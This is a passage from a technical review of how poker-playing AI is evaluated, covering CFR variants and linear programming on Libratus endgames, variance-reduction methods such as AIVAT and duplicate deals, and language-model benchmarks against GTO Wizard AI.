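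In the same experiment, ReBeL's value network learned nothing useful when the researchers trained it on randomly generated ranges instead of those that arise in self-play. The test's starting ranges are also unlike those in HUNL. Nobody can fold or raise before the turn, so every private hand is equally likely when the betting starts, whereas HUNL players would already have folded many weak hands and raised with many strong ones. Another limitation is that the final measurement used a single set of turn cards.

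### The endgames from Libratus's matches

Endgames from real matches avoid artificial ranges. In *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization*, Brown and Sandholm (2018) used four endgames that their program Libratus had generated. They published the ranges, pots and public cards, but not the exact bets Libratus had considered. Their tests allowed opening bets of half the pot, the whole pot and all-in, and raises of the pot and all-in.

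| Endgame | Starts on | Pot in chips | Stack left, as a multiple of the pot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | turn | 500 | 39.5 |
| 2 | turn | 4,780 | 3.7 |
| 3 | river | 500 | 39.5 |
| 4 | river | 3,750 | 4.8 |

"Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization" examines whether CFR finds an equilibrium faster if it gradually gives less weight to its early iterations. One of its examples shows why it might. Suppose a player chooses between three actions worth 0, 1 and −1,000,000. CFR plays each with equal probability on the first iteration, and the third action is so bad that the other two start with large, nearly equal regrets of 333,333 and 333,334. CFR+ then needs 471,407 iterations to settle entirely on the action worth 1. Linear CFR, which weights iteration t by t, needs only 970.

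Discounted CFR (DCFR) is a more moderate version. After iteration t, it multiplies positive regrets by t^1.5/(t^1.5 + 1) and halves negative ones. It also gives later strategies more weight in the average. DCFR matched or beat CFR+ in every game tested, usually beating it by a factor of two or three.

The results for the other variants depended on the size of the pot. Linear CFR did especially well in the two small-pot endgames, 1 and 3, where a player can lose nearly 40 times the pot by going all-in with the wrong hand. Counting the latest iteration twice made linear CFR faster in those two endgames and slower in the other two. Replacing regret matching with another rule, NormalHedge, had the same mixed effect on DCFR. Testing only on the small-pot endgames would have made both changes look like improvements. NormalHedge also made each iteration take five times as long, so DCFR took more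 time overall even where it needed fewer iterations.

### Linear programming against CFR

In *Sparsified Linear Programming for Zero-Sum Equilibrium Finding*, Zhang and Sandholm (2020) used eight river endgames from Libratus's matches and one small turn endgame they made themselves. They wanted to revive linear programming, a general method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints. It can find equilibria almost exactly, but researchers had largely abandoned it for big games because it needs an enormous table of payoffs for pairs of action sequences.

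When the hands in a river endgame are sorted by strength, each beats those on one side of it and loses to those on the other, so the winning entries in this table form a triangle. One large block of identical entries covers much of the triangle, and the two smaller triangles that remain can be divided the same way. A program can store each block as one list of rows and one list of columns. For n hands, this takes about n log n numbers instead of n², or roughly 10,000 instead of a million for 1,000 hands.

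Their algorithm finds such patterns without knowing the rules of poker. It reduced the tables by factors of 52 to 80. In the first river endgame, the number of entries fell from 58.7 million to 740,218, memory use from 5,569 MB to 259 MB, and solving time from 2,904 seconds to 364 seconds, plus 145 seconds for the compression.

Zhang and Sandholm then ran DCFR for as long as the faster of two linear programming methods took, including compression time. The table gives the remaining Nash gap in mbb/hand. This gap is the sum of what the two players could each gain by switching to a best response.

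| Endgame | Pot in big blinds | Time in seconds | Gap, linear programming | Gap, DCFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River 1 | 5 | 509 | 0.00007 | 0.21 |
| River 2 | 21 | 238 | 0.00008 | 0.24 |
| River 3 | 5 | 591 | 0.00006 | 0.26 |
| River 4 | 10 | 389 | 0.00010 | 0.27 |
| River 5 | 5 | 366 | 0.00007 | 0.33 |
| River 6 | 36 | 109 | 0.00011 | 0.79 |
| River 7 | 37.5 | 89 | 0.00018 | 0.49 |
| River 8 | 25 | 135 | 0.00010 | 0.26 |
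| Turn | 200 | 726 | 0.0033 | 0.0010 |

Linear programming was thousands of times more accurate than DCFR on the river, while DCFR was about three times more accurate on the turn and used less than a tenth of the memory. The river difference matters less for playing poker than it appears to, because DCFR's gap of 0.79 mbb/hand there means an average exploitability of about 0.4, below the 1 mbb/hand at which Bowling and colleagues called limit hold'em essentially solved.

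The comparison also depended on the code. Zhang and Sandholm estimate that their DCFR program, written for turn endgames, was about 20 times slower on the river than a program designed for it would be. But DCFR also used poker-specific shortcuts that made it roughly 1,000 times faster, and linear programming had no such shortcuts. Their result is therefore stronger evidence for linear programming in games without specialised code than in poker.

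The solving time for the seventh river endgame depended heavily on the list of bets and the size of the pot. With Libratus's own, longer list of bets, the endgame had 129,222 action sequences instead of 47,152, and the simplex method, one of the two linear programming methods, took 295 seconds instead of 21. Doubling the pot in this larger version cut the number of sequences to 61,062 and the time to 54 seconds, because the players had less room to raise.

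### Test games in papers from 2025 and 2026

Newer papers still use both toy games and endgames. Kubíček and colleagues used Leduc to measure exploitability exactly, and Li and Huang used a single river endgame for their real-time solver.

ReBeL has a successor, Li and Huang's *TurboReBeL* (2026), whose title gives a 250-fold acceleration in learning. *PokerSkill* lists *TurboReBeL* among recent advances in solving efficiency.

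### Whether small games rank algorithms correctly

The fastest algorithm on a toy game can be slower than others on a hold'em endgame. *Faster Game Solving via Predictive Blackwell Approachability* (Farina, Kroer and Sandholm, 2020) compared DCFR and CFR+ with a new algorithm, PCFR+, which predicts that the next iteration's payoffs will resemble the last ones and adjusts its strategy in advance. PCFR+ was the fastest on Kuhn poker, but DCFR was the fastest on both Leduc and a river endgame from Libratus's matches.

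PCFR+ depends on accurate predictions. In the bidding game Goofspiel, its average prediction error was around 10^-5, and it clearly beat the other algorithms. In the river endgame, the error was around 10^-3, and PCFR+ did about as well as CFR+. The ranking was reversed outside poker, where DCFR was often slower than CFR+ and PCFR+ was sometimes ahead of both by several orders of magnitude.

Leduc and the river endgame gave similar results in that comparison, but Leduc is not always a reliable guide. Zhang and Sandholm tested two linear programming methods, simplex and barrier, on a 13-rank version of Leduc. Simplex took 2.4 seconds and barrier took 0.24. On the eight river endgames, however, simplex was 4 to 34 times faster than barrier, while on the turn endgame it was nearly 7 times slower.

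A game can also be too easy to show a difference between two methods. Goykhman compared CFR with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best strategies from a population and varies them at random. Both did similarly well on von Neumann's poker model, where the players' numbers determine who has the better hand. In flop poker, where the public cards can make any private hand the best, CFR gave less noisy results and converged better.

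The best evidence that lessons from small games can carry over is *Faster Game Solving via Hyperparameter Schedules*, a 2026 conference paper by Zhang, McAleer and Sandholm. They make DCFR and PCFR+ discount early strategies much more heavily at first, then relax the discount as the strategies improve. They chose their schedules using three small games and report faster convergence across 17 games, including large poker games, without adjusting the schedules for each one. The best initial discount exponent still varied between games. It was 30 in Kuhn poker and 15 in one version of Goofspiel, while in a larger version of Leduc the results kept improving as the exponent rose.

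## How players are scored in the full game

Researchers can compute exactly how exploitable a strategy is in Leduc hold'em or a river endgame, but not in full HUNL. In the full game, they run matches and count the chips, or they use a program that searches for a strategy's weaknesses and record how much it wins. A match only shows how two particular players do against each other, and luck can obscure even that for tens of thousands of hands.

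### How many hands a match needs

If single-hand results have a standard deviation of s big blinds, the win rate measured over n hands has a standard error of 100s/√n bb/100. The measured win rate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true one about 95% of the time. The table uses s = 10 as an illustration.

| Hands | Standard error (bb/100) | 95% margin (bb/100) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | ±196 |
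| 5,000 | 14 | ±28 |
| 120,000 | 2.9 | ±5.7 |

A professional aims to win about 5 bb/100. At this standard deviation, a measured lead of that size becomes statistically significant only after about 154,000 hands. One person playing 200 hands an hour would need 770 hours.

Real matches can be noisier than this. When four professionals played 80,000 hands against Claudico in 2015, they finished $732,713 ahead. With a big blind of $100, that is 9.2 bb/100, or 2.6 standard errors if the standard deviation was 10. But Carnegie Mellon University, where researchers built Claudico, called the match a statistical tie and reported that the lead was not quite statistically significant, which implies a standard deviation of at least 13. Calling it a tie is generous to Claudico, because the best estimate of the professionals' win rate was still nearly twice what they would normally aim for.

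Programs of similar strength are even harder to separate. In 2014 the Annual Computer Poker Competition ranked its no-limit entrants in two ways. One ranking showed no significant difference among Prelude, Hyperborean and Slumbot, and the other showed none among Nyx, Prelude and Slumbot.

Some tests of language models use far fewer hands. *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (Xia, Tian and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies six-player poker and Pokémon, but an appendix reports nine language models playing 100 hands each against Slumbot. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, won 1.54 big blinds a hand, while GPT-5 lost 0.73. Luck could easily produce even this very large gap of 227 bb/100, because with a standard deviation of 10 big blinds a hand, the difference between two 100-hand results has a standard error of 141 bb/100.

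Other numbers in the same table are just as implausible. GPT-5-mini won 2.36 big blinds a hand, 12 times the rate at which GTO Wizard AI beat Slumbot over 150,000 hands. Qwen3-1.7B ranks first in a second column, headed "vs. Slumbot", although it had the second-worst average return. The test also checked or called automatically whenever it could not extract an action from a model's answer. This happened in 79 of Qwen3-4B's 258 decisions, and in more than half of the decisions by a version of that model with extended reasoning. Three losses, of 5.7, 3.5 and 2.5 big blinds a hand, exceed the 95% margin of 1.96 and may reflect a real weakness. All three were by small Qwen3 models.

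### Duplicate deals and AIVAT

Organisers can reduce the effect of luck by dealing the same cards twice. Suppose two programs play Ann and Ben's hand, and the program in Ben's seat wins 4,700 chips. The organisers clear both programs' memories, swap their seats and deal the same cards again. If the other program wins only 3,500 chips from Ben's seat, the first is ahead by 1,200 over the two deals, and each has held the better cards once.

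People would remember a hand if they replayed it with the cards swapped, so a duplicate match against humans needs two players in separate rooms. Each is dealt the cards that the program holds against the other. Duplicate deals remove only part of the luck, because the two hands can develop differently. If one human folds on the flop and the other continues, the turn and river affect only one of the two results.

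AIVAT, which Neil Burch and three colleagues published in 2016, removes more luck and needs no second deal. An all-in bet is the simplest case. Suppose Ann and Ben are all in on the turn for 5,000 chips each. Ann wins with 12 of the 44 remaining cards: any spade, which completes her flush, or any ace, which gives her the higher pair. Her average share of the 10,000-chip pot is 2,727, so she loses 2,273 on average. If she wins the hand, she gains 5,000, which is 7,273 better than average. If she loses it, she loses 5,000, which is 2,727 worse. AIVAT subtracts this difference from her result, so she scores −2,273 either way.

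A card's exact value is unknown while betting remains, so AIVAT estimates it. After each deal, it subtracts the estimated value of the card dealt and adds the average estimate for all the cards that could have been dealt. This correction averages zero however poor the estimates are, so poor estimates leave more noise in the score without biasing it. If researchers know one player's strategy, AIVAT also corrects for that player's random choices and averages over the private hands the player could have held.

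Provost and colleagues use AIVAT in their benchmark, where GTO Wizard AI is the player with the known strategy. GPT-5.4 won 29.05 bb/100 in actual chips over 5,000 hands. Averaging over the hands that GTO Wizard AI could have held reduces this to 5.52. Subtracting 9.59 for lucky cards and 13.77 for choices by GTO Wizard AI that happened to favour GPT-5.4 leaves −17.84, so GPT-5.4 was probably losing heavily to a superhuman program despite finishing ahead in chips. Provost and colleagues report that AIVAT cuts the standard deviation to about a third, so a match needs only about a tenth as many hands.

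### How local best response searches for weaknesses

Lisý and Bowling's local best response method estimates exploitability more directly. It requires the probability that the program under test would take each action with each private hand. It uses these probabilities and Bayes' rule to track the program's range, as Ben could with Ann's. It then chooses its own action as if both players would only check or call for the rest of the hand.

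Suppose the pot is P and local best response is considering a bet of b. If the tested program folds with probability f, and local best response beats a fraction w of the hands that call, the bet is worth

f × P + (1 − f) × (w × (P + b) − (1 − w) × b)

For example, suppose the pot is 1,000 chips and local best response's hand beats 30% of the program's range, so checking is worth 300 chips. If local best response bet 1,000, the program would fold 60% of its range, and the hand beats 10% of the rest. Betting is then worth 600 + 0.4 × (200 − 900) = 320 chips, so local best response bets.

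The method's average winnings over many hands are a lower bound on exploitability, apart from sampling error, because a true best response would win at least as much. The bound can be loose, since the method never plans a bluff over several rounds. The method can also miss a weakness entirely, as it did with Lisý and Bowling's ungrouped program.

The method suits programs whose probabilities are easy to look up. With a language model, a researcher would have to ask how it would play each of up to 1,326 hands after every action, and repeat each question to learn the frequencies. This would be very slow, since GPT-5.4 took nearly eight minutes to play a single hand in the benchmark.

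### DeepStack and Libratus against professionals

DeepStack and Libratus can each claim to have been the first program to beat professionals at HUNL. DeepStack played its match first, but Libratus faced stronger specialists.

| | DeepStack | Libratus |
|---|---|---|
| Match | November–December 2016, online | January 2017, in a Pittsburgh casino |
| Opponents | 33 professionals from 17 countries | four heads-up specialists |
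| Hands | 44,852 | 120,000 |
| Prizes | for the top three finishers | $200,000, divided by performance |
| Program's winnings | 492 mbb/hand | 147 mbb/hand |

Moravčík and colleagues recruited DeepStack's opponents through the International Federation of Poker and asked each to play 3,000 hands within four weeks. Only 11 finished. DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin and was also ahead of the eleventh. These individual results depended on AIVAT to reduce variance, because with a standard deviation of 10 big blinds per hand, an uncorrected 3,000-hand match would have a standard error of 18 bb/100. Over all the hands, the corrected win rate was 486 mbb/hand, close to the raw figure.

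According to Scientific American's *Time to Fold, Humans*, DeepStack broke the game into smaller pieces and worked through them during play instead of storing a strategy for the whole game. At each decision, it solved a subgame with a few bet sizes and a limited number of future actions. Neural networks estimated what each private hand would be worth beyond that point. The researchers had trained these networks on 10 million random turn situations and 1 million random flop situations. Solving the turn situations took more than 175 core-years, or about 1.5 million core-hours, where a core-hour is one processor core running for an hour. During play, DeepStack needed only one graphics card and a few seconds per decision.

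Libratus relied more on computation before the match. It played the first two rounds mainly from a blueprint and used nested subgame solving from the turn onwards. The professionals could study their hands together each evening and look for weaknesses. Overnight, Libratus computed responses to the bet sizes missing from its blueprint that they had used most often. *PokerSkill* puts Libratus's total computation at more than 15 million core-hours, about ten times what DeepStack's turn situations needed.

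Digital Trends' *Machine defeats humanity's best players in a 20-day Texas Hold'em poker marathon* reports that Libratus won $1,766,250 in virtual money. Over 120,000 hands with a $100 big blind, that is 147 mbb/hand, or 14.7 bb/100. This is about five standard errors from zero if the standard deviation is 10 big blinds per hand. The match used duplicate deals, and Libratus finished ahead of all four players.

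DeepStack was the first program to beat professionals by a statistically significant margin, but its opponents were a weaker test than those Libratus faced. Most did not specialise in the heads-up game, and only the top three won prizes, so those who were behind had a reason to gamble. Together they lost about two thirds of the most they could have lost by folding every hand. Libratus provides stronger evidence of superhuman play because its opponents were leading specialists with money at stake on every part of the result. The opponents were too different for the two win rates to show which program was better.

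### Slumbot and GTO Wizard AI

Matches against professionals are slow and expensive, so researchers need an opponent that is always available. For several years this was Slumbot, which its creator, Eric Jackson, opened to other people's programs in 2021. Slumbot uses a strategy that he computed in advance from an abstraction, so it cannot work out a new response during a hand.

GTO Wizard AI, which computes its strategy during play, beat Slumbot by 19.4 ± 4.1 bb/100 over 150,000 hands in 2022. It combines equilibrium-finding algorithms with neural networks trained on hundreds of millions of hands of self-play. It can also play with other stack sizes and more than two players. Provost and colleagues conclude from the match that GTO Wizard AI is the strongest no-limit hold'em program. The match clearly shows that it is better than Slumbot, but not how it compares with Libratus or DeepStack.

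GTO Wizard sells poker training tools built around this program and also runs the benchmark, so it controls the opponent, the luck correction and the leaderboard. Provost and colleagues, who work there, describe the program's exploitability as close to zero but publish no measurement of it. Outsiders cannot run local best response on the program because they cannot see its probabilities. Entrants can count the chips they win, but they can learn little from that total over 5,000 hands, as GPT-5.4's result shows.

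### Language models against GTO Wizard AI

In March 2026, Provost and colleagues reported on a test in which a range of language models each played 5,000 hands. At every decision, the model received a text description of its cards, the betting so far and its legal actions. It had no calculator or other tools. The researchers told the model that its opponent was a solver approximating an equilibrium, and asked for an action with a sentence or two of explanation.

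| Player | Actual chips (bb/100) | Luck-adjusted (bb/100) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −26.3 | −16.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | +29.1 | −17.8 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +20.9 | −20.4 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −12.5 | −22.3 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.4 | −30.8 | 2.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −53.2 | −41.4 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −54.9 | −57.5 | 6.9 |
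| Grok 4, high reasoning | −85.7 | −60.0 | 7.7 |
| Always folds | −63.1 | −64.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4 | −173.1 | −136.2 | 13.1 |

The top four models are too close to rank. GPT-5.3 did 6.2 bb/100 better than Claude Opus 4.5, which is about one standard error of the difference, but its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is nearly four standard errors. Reasoning at length before answering made a large difference. Without it, GPT-5.4 did about as badly as a player who always folds. GPT-4, which OpenAI released less than three years before GPT-5.3, lost more than twice as much.

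The margins of error in the benchmark paper's summary table all have the same label, but those for the GPT-5 models are one standard error and most of the others are about two. So Claude Opus 4.6 has a margin of 8.6 bb/100 in the summary and 4.4 in the detailed results. *PokerSkill* gives the smaller figure for the same 5,000 hands, expressed as 44 mbb/hand.

Some of the losses come from misreading the cards. GPT-5.3 misread its own hand about 2% of the time, usually by treating cards of different suits as suited, which makes a flush seem more likely than it is. GPT-4 described a board with three fives as five of a kind, which is impossible with a standard deck. *PokerSkill* cites an example in which Claude Opus 4.6 misread its hand as a king and a queen with "complete air" (nothing of value) when its cards made a full house.

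Provost and colleagues think such errors explain only part of the gap. The models also seemed to base their play only on the hand they held, rather than on the whole range of hands they could have. For example, when GPT-5.3 faced a raise before the flop, it raised again only with its very best hands and called with almost everything else.

### What an expert guide adds

*PokerSkill*, from May 2026, tests whether a guide written by experienced poker players helps language models choose better actions. GPT-5.5 lost 132 ± 25 mbb/hand to GTO Wizard AI when given ordinary instructions and 57 ± 21 when given the guide. Claude Opus 4.6's loss fell from 204 to 80, and Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 170 to 87.

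Before each decision, ordinary code assigns the hand to one of 23 classes, matches the betting to one of about 60 patterns, and retrieves only the advice for that situation. The model therefore doesn't have to identify its own hand, a step that led to some of the errors in the earlier tests.

The guide also gives each hand a budget for attack and another for defence. For example, a player who pairs the highest public card and has the best possible side card starts with 3 units of attack and 4 of defence in an ordinary pot. Bets use up the budget, and larger bets use more. The code uses the remaining budget to determine which actions to offer the model, and the model chooses among them. This helps the model stay consistent from one round to the next, because a hand strong enough for two large bets may not be strong enough for a third.

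The researchers also tested the guide without a language model by always taking the first action on the list. The guide alone lost 132 ± 19 mbb/hand, the same as GPT-5.5 alone, so GPT-5.5 with the guide did better than either one separately. The evidence for the other models is less clear. Claude Opus 4.7 with the guide lost 87 ± 64 mbb/hand, which is 45 less than the guide alone lost, but that difference is smaller than the ± 64 margin.

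*PokerSkill* labels its margins of error as one standard error in the main table but as 95% confidence intervals in an appendix. GPT-5.5's true loss with the guide could plausibly be between 16 and 98 mbb/hand if the margins are standard errors, or between 36 and 78 if they are 95% intervals.

The title of *PokerSkill* calls this "expert-level" poker, though its main results include no human player for comparison. The system does not consult a solver during play, but its human authors had learned from solvers, so the score measures how well a model can use expert advice. GPT-5.5's loss of 132 better measures what the model could do without that advice.

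### Tournaments between language models

Other tests have language models play each other. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced a three-day HUNL tournament between eight models in February 2026, run by Google DeepMind and the data science platform Kaggle.

Several contests use more than two players. In Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, 17 models played 20,000 hands at tables of ten. GPT-5.2 had the highest rating, but only slightly above much cheaper models. OpenAI's o3 won a five-day tournament of nine models, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament*. In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues had models write poker programs, which then played in a six-player tournament. Claude 4 Sonnet's program won.

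A model's rank in these contests depends on who else entered, so it does not measure how close the model is to sound play. But the contests let a model gain by recognising and exploiting weak opponents, which it has little chance to do against GTO Wizard AI.

### What a fixed opponent leaves unpunished

Provost and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mistake. An expected-value mistake is an action that an equilibrium strategy never takes and that loses money against a perfect opponent. A frequency mistake is an action that the equilibrium strategy sometimes takes but the player takes too often or too rarely. GTO Wizard AI does not adjust to its opponent, so the benchmark detects only expected-value mistakes.

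The earlier river example, in which Ann has 20 winning hands and 60 losing ones, shows how much this can miss. Against an equilibrium opponent, who calls half the time, she averages 375 chips whether she bluffs with ten losing hands, none of them or all 60. A benchmark with this opponent would give all three strategies the same score. But an opponent who knew that Ann always bluffed would call every bet, and she would lose 250 chips on average, so her exploitability would be 625 chips.

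GTO Wizard AI always responds as if GPT-5.3 were playing a balanced strategy, so it doesn't exploit predictable patterns in GPT-5.3's play. GPT-5.3's re-raises before the flop are probably an example of such a pattern in actual play. An opponent who noticed that GPT-5.3 re-raised only with very strong hands could fold most weaker hands and lose fewer chips.

The same problem affects the comparison between language models and Slumbot. *PokerSkill* reports that its guided models outperform Slumbot, based on losses to GTO Wizard AI of 57 to 87 mbb/hand for the models and 194 for Slumbot. It acknowledges that the comparison is indirect. Slumbot played in 2022 and the language models in 2026, so they may also have faced different versions of GTO Wizard AI.

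Even if the opponents were identical, a smaller loss would not show that a player is less exploitable. Competition programs including a 2016 version of Slumbot lost more than 3,000 mbb/hand to local best response, over 15 times what the later version of Slumbot lost to GTO Wizard AI. The guided models could have weaknesses at least as large.

### Whether the benchmark is used up

The contest between specialised programs and people at HUNL was essentially over in 2017. Slumbot is no longer a demanding opponent, since Kubíček and colleagues matched it with a network that took little compute to train. Another win over Slumbot would be little evidence of a new method's merit unless the method used unusually little compute or was unusually general.

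Researchers don't know the exact exploitability of any strong HUNL program, so how close these programs are to equilibrium is still an open question. DeepStack's success against local best response is encouraging, but a better attack might still find a weakness. Progress would require stronger ways to search for exploits and access to the programs being tested.

The benchmark still separates good language-model players from poor ones, but it is becoming less able to distinguish among the best. Unaided losses fell from 136 bb/100 for GPT-4 to 16 for GPT-5.3 and 13 for GPT-5.5, and the last improvement is within the margin of error. A player cannot expect to win much from an opponent near equilibrium, so the highest realistic score is around zero. According to GTO Wizard's *AI Poker Leaderboard*, no major language model has won. The detailed scores from March and May 2026 cover models that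 their developers have since replaced, so they do not show how well the newest models play.

Measuring the remaining differences will be expensive. GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents a hand with the guide, and halving its margin of error would take four times as many hands, which means at least 20,000 hands and $6,000. In *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, Lanctot (2026) reduces the number of matches needed to keep game benchmarks up to date by scheduling more of them between models whose order is still uncertain. On a set of ten games, this took about 62% fewer episodes.

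More hands would make the scores more precise but would still not reveal frequency mistakes. Provost and colleagues suggest adding an opponent that models the player and adapts. This would make the benchmark harder without changing the rules of poker, and players would start to lose chips through predictable habits such as GPT-5.3's re-raises.
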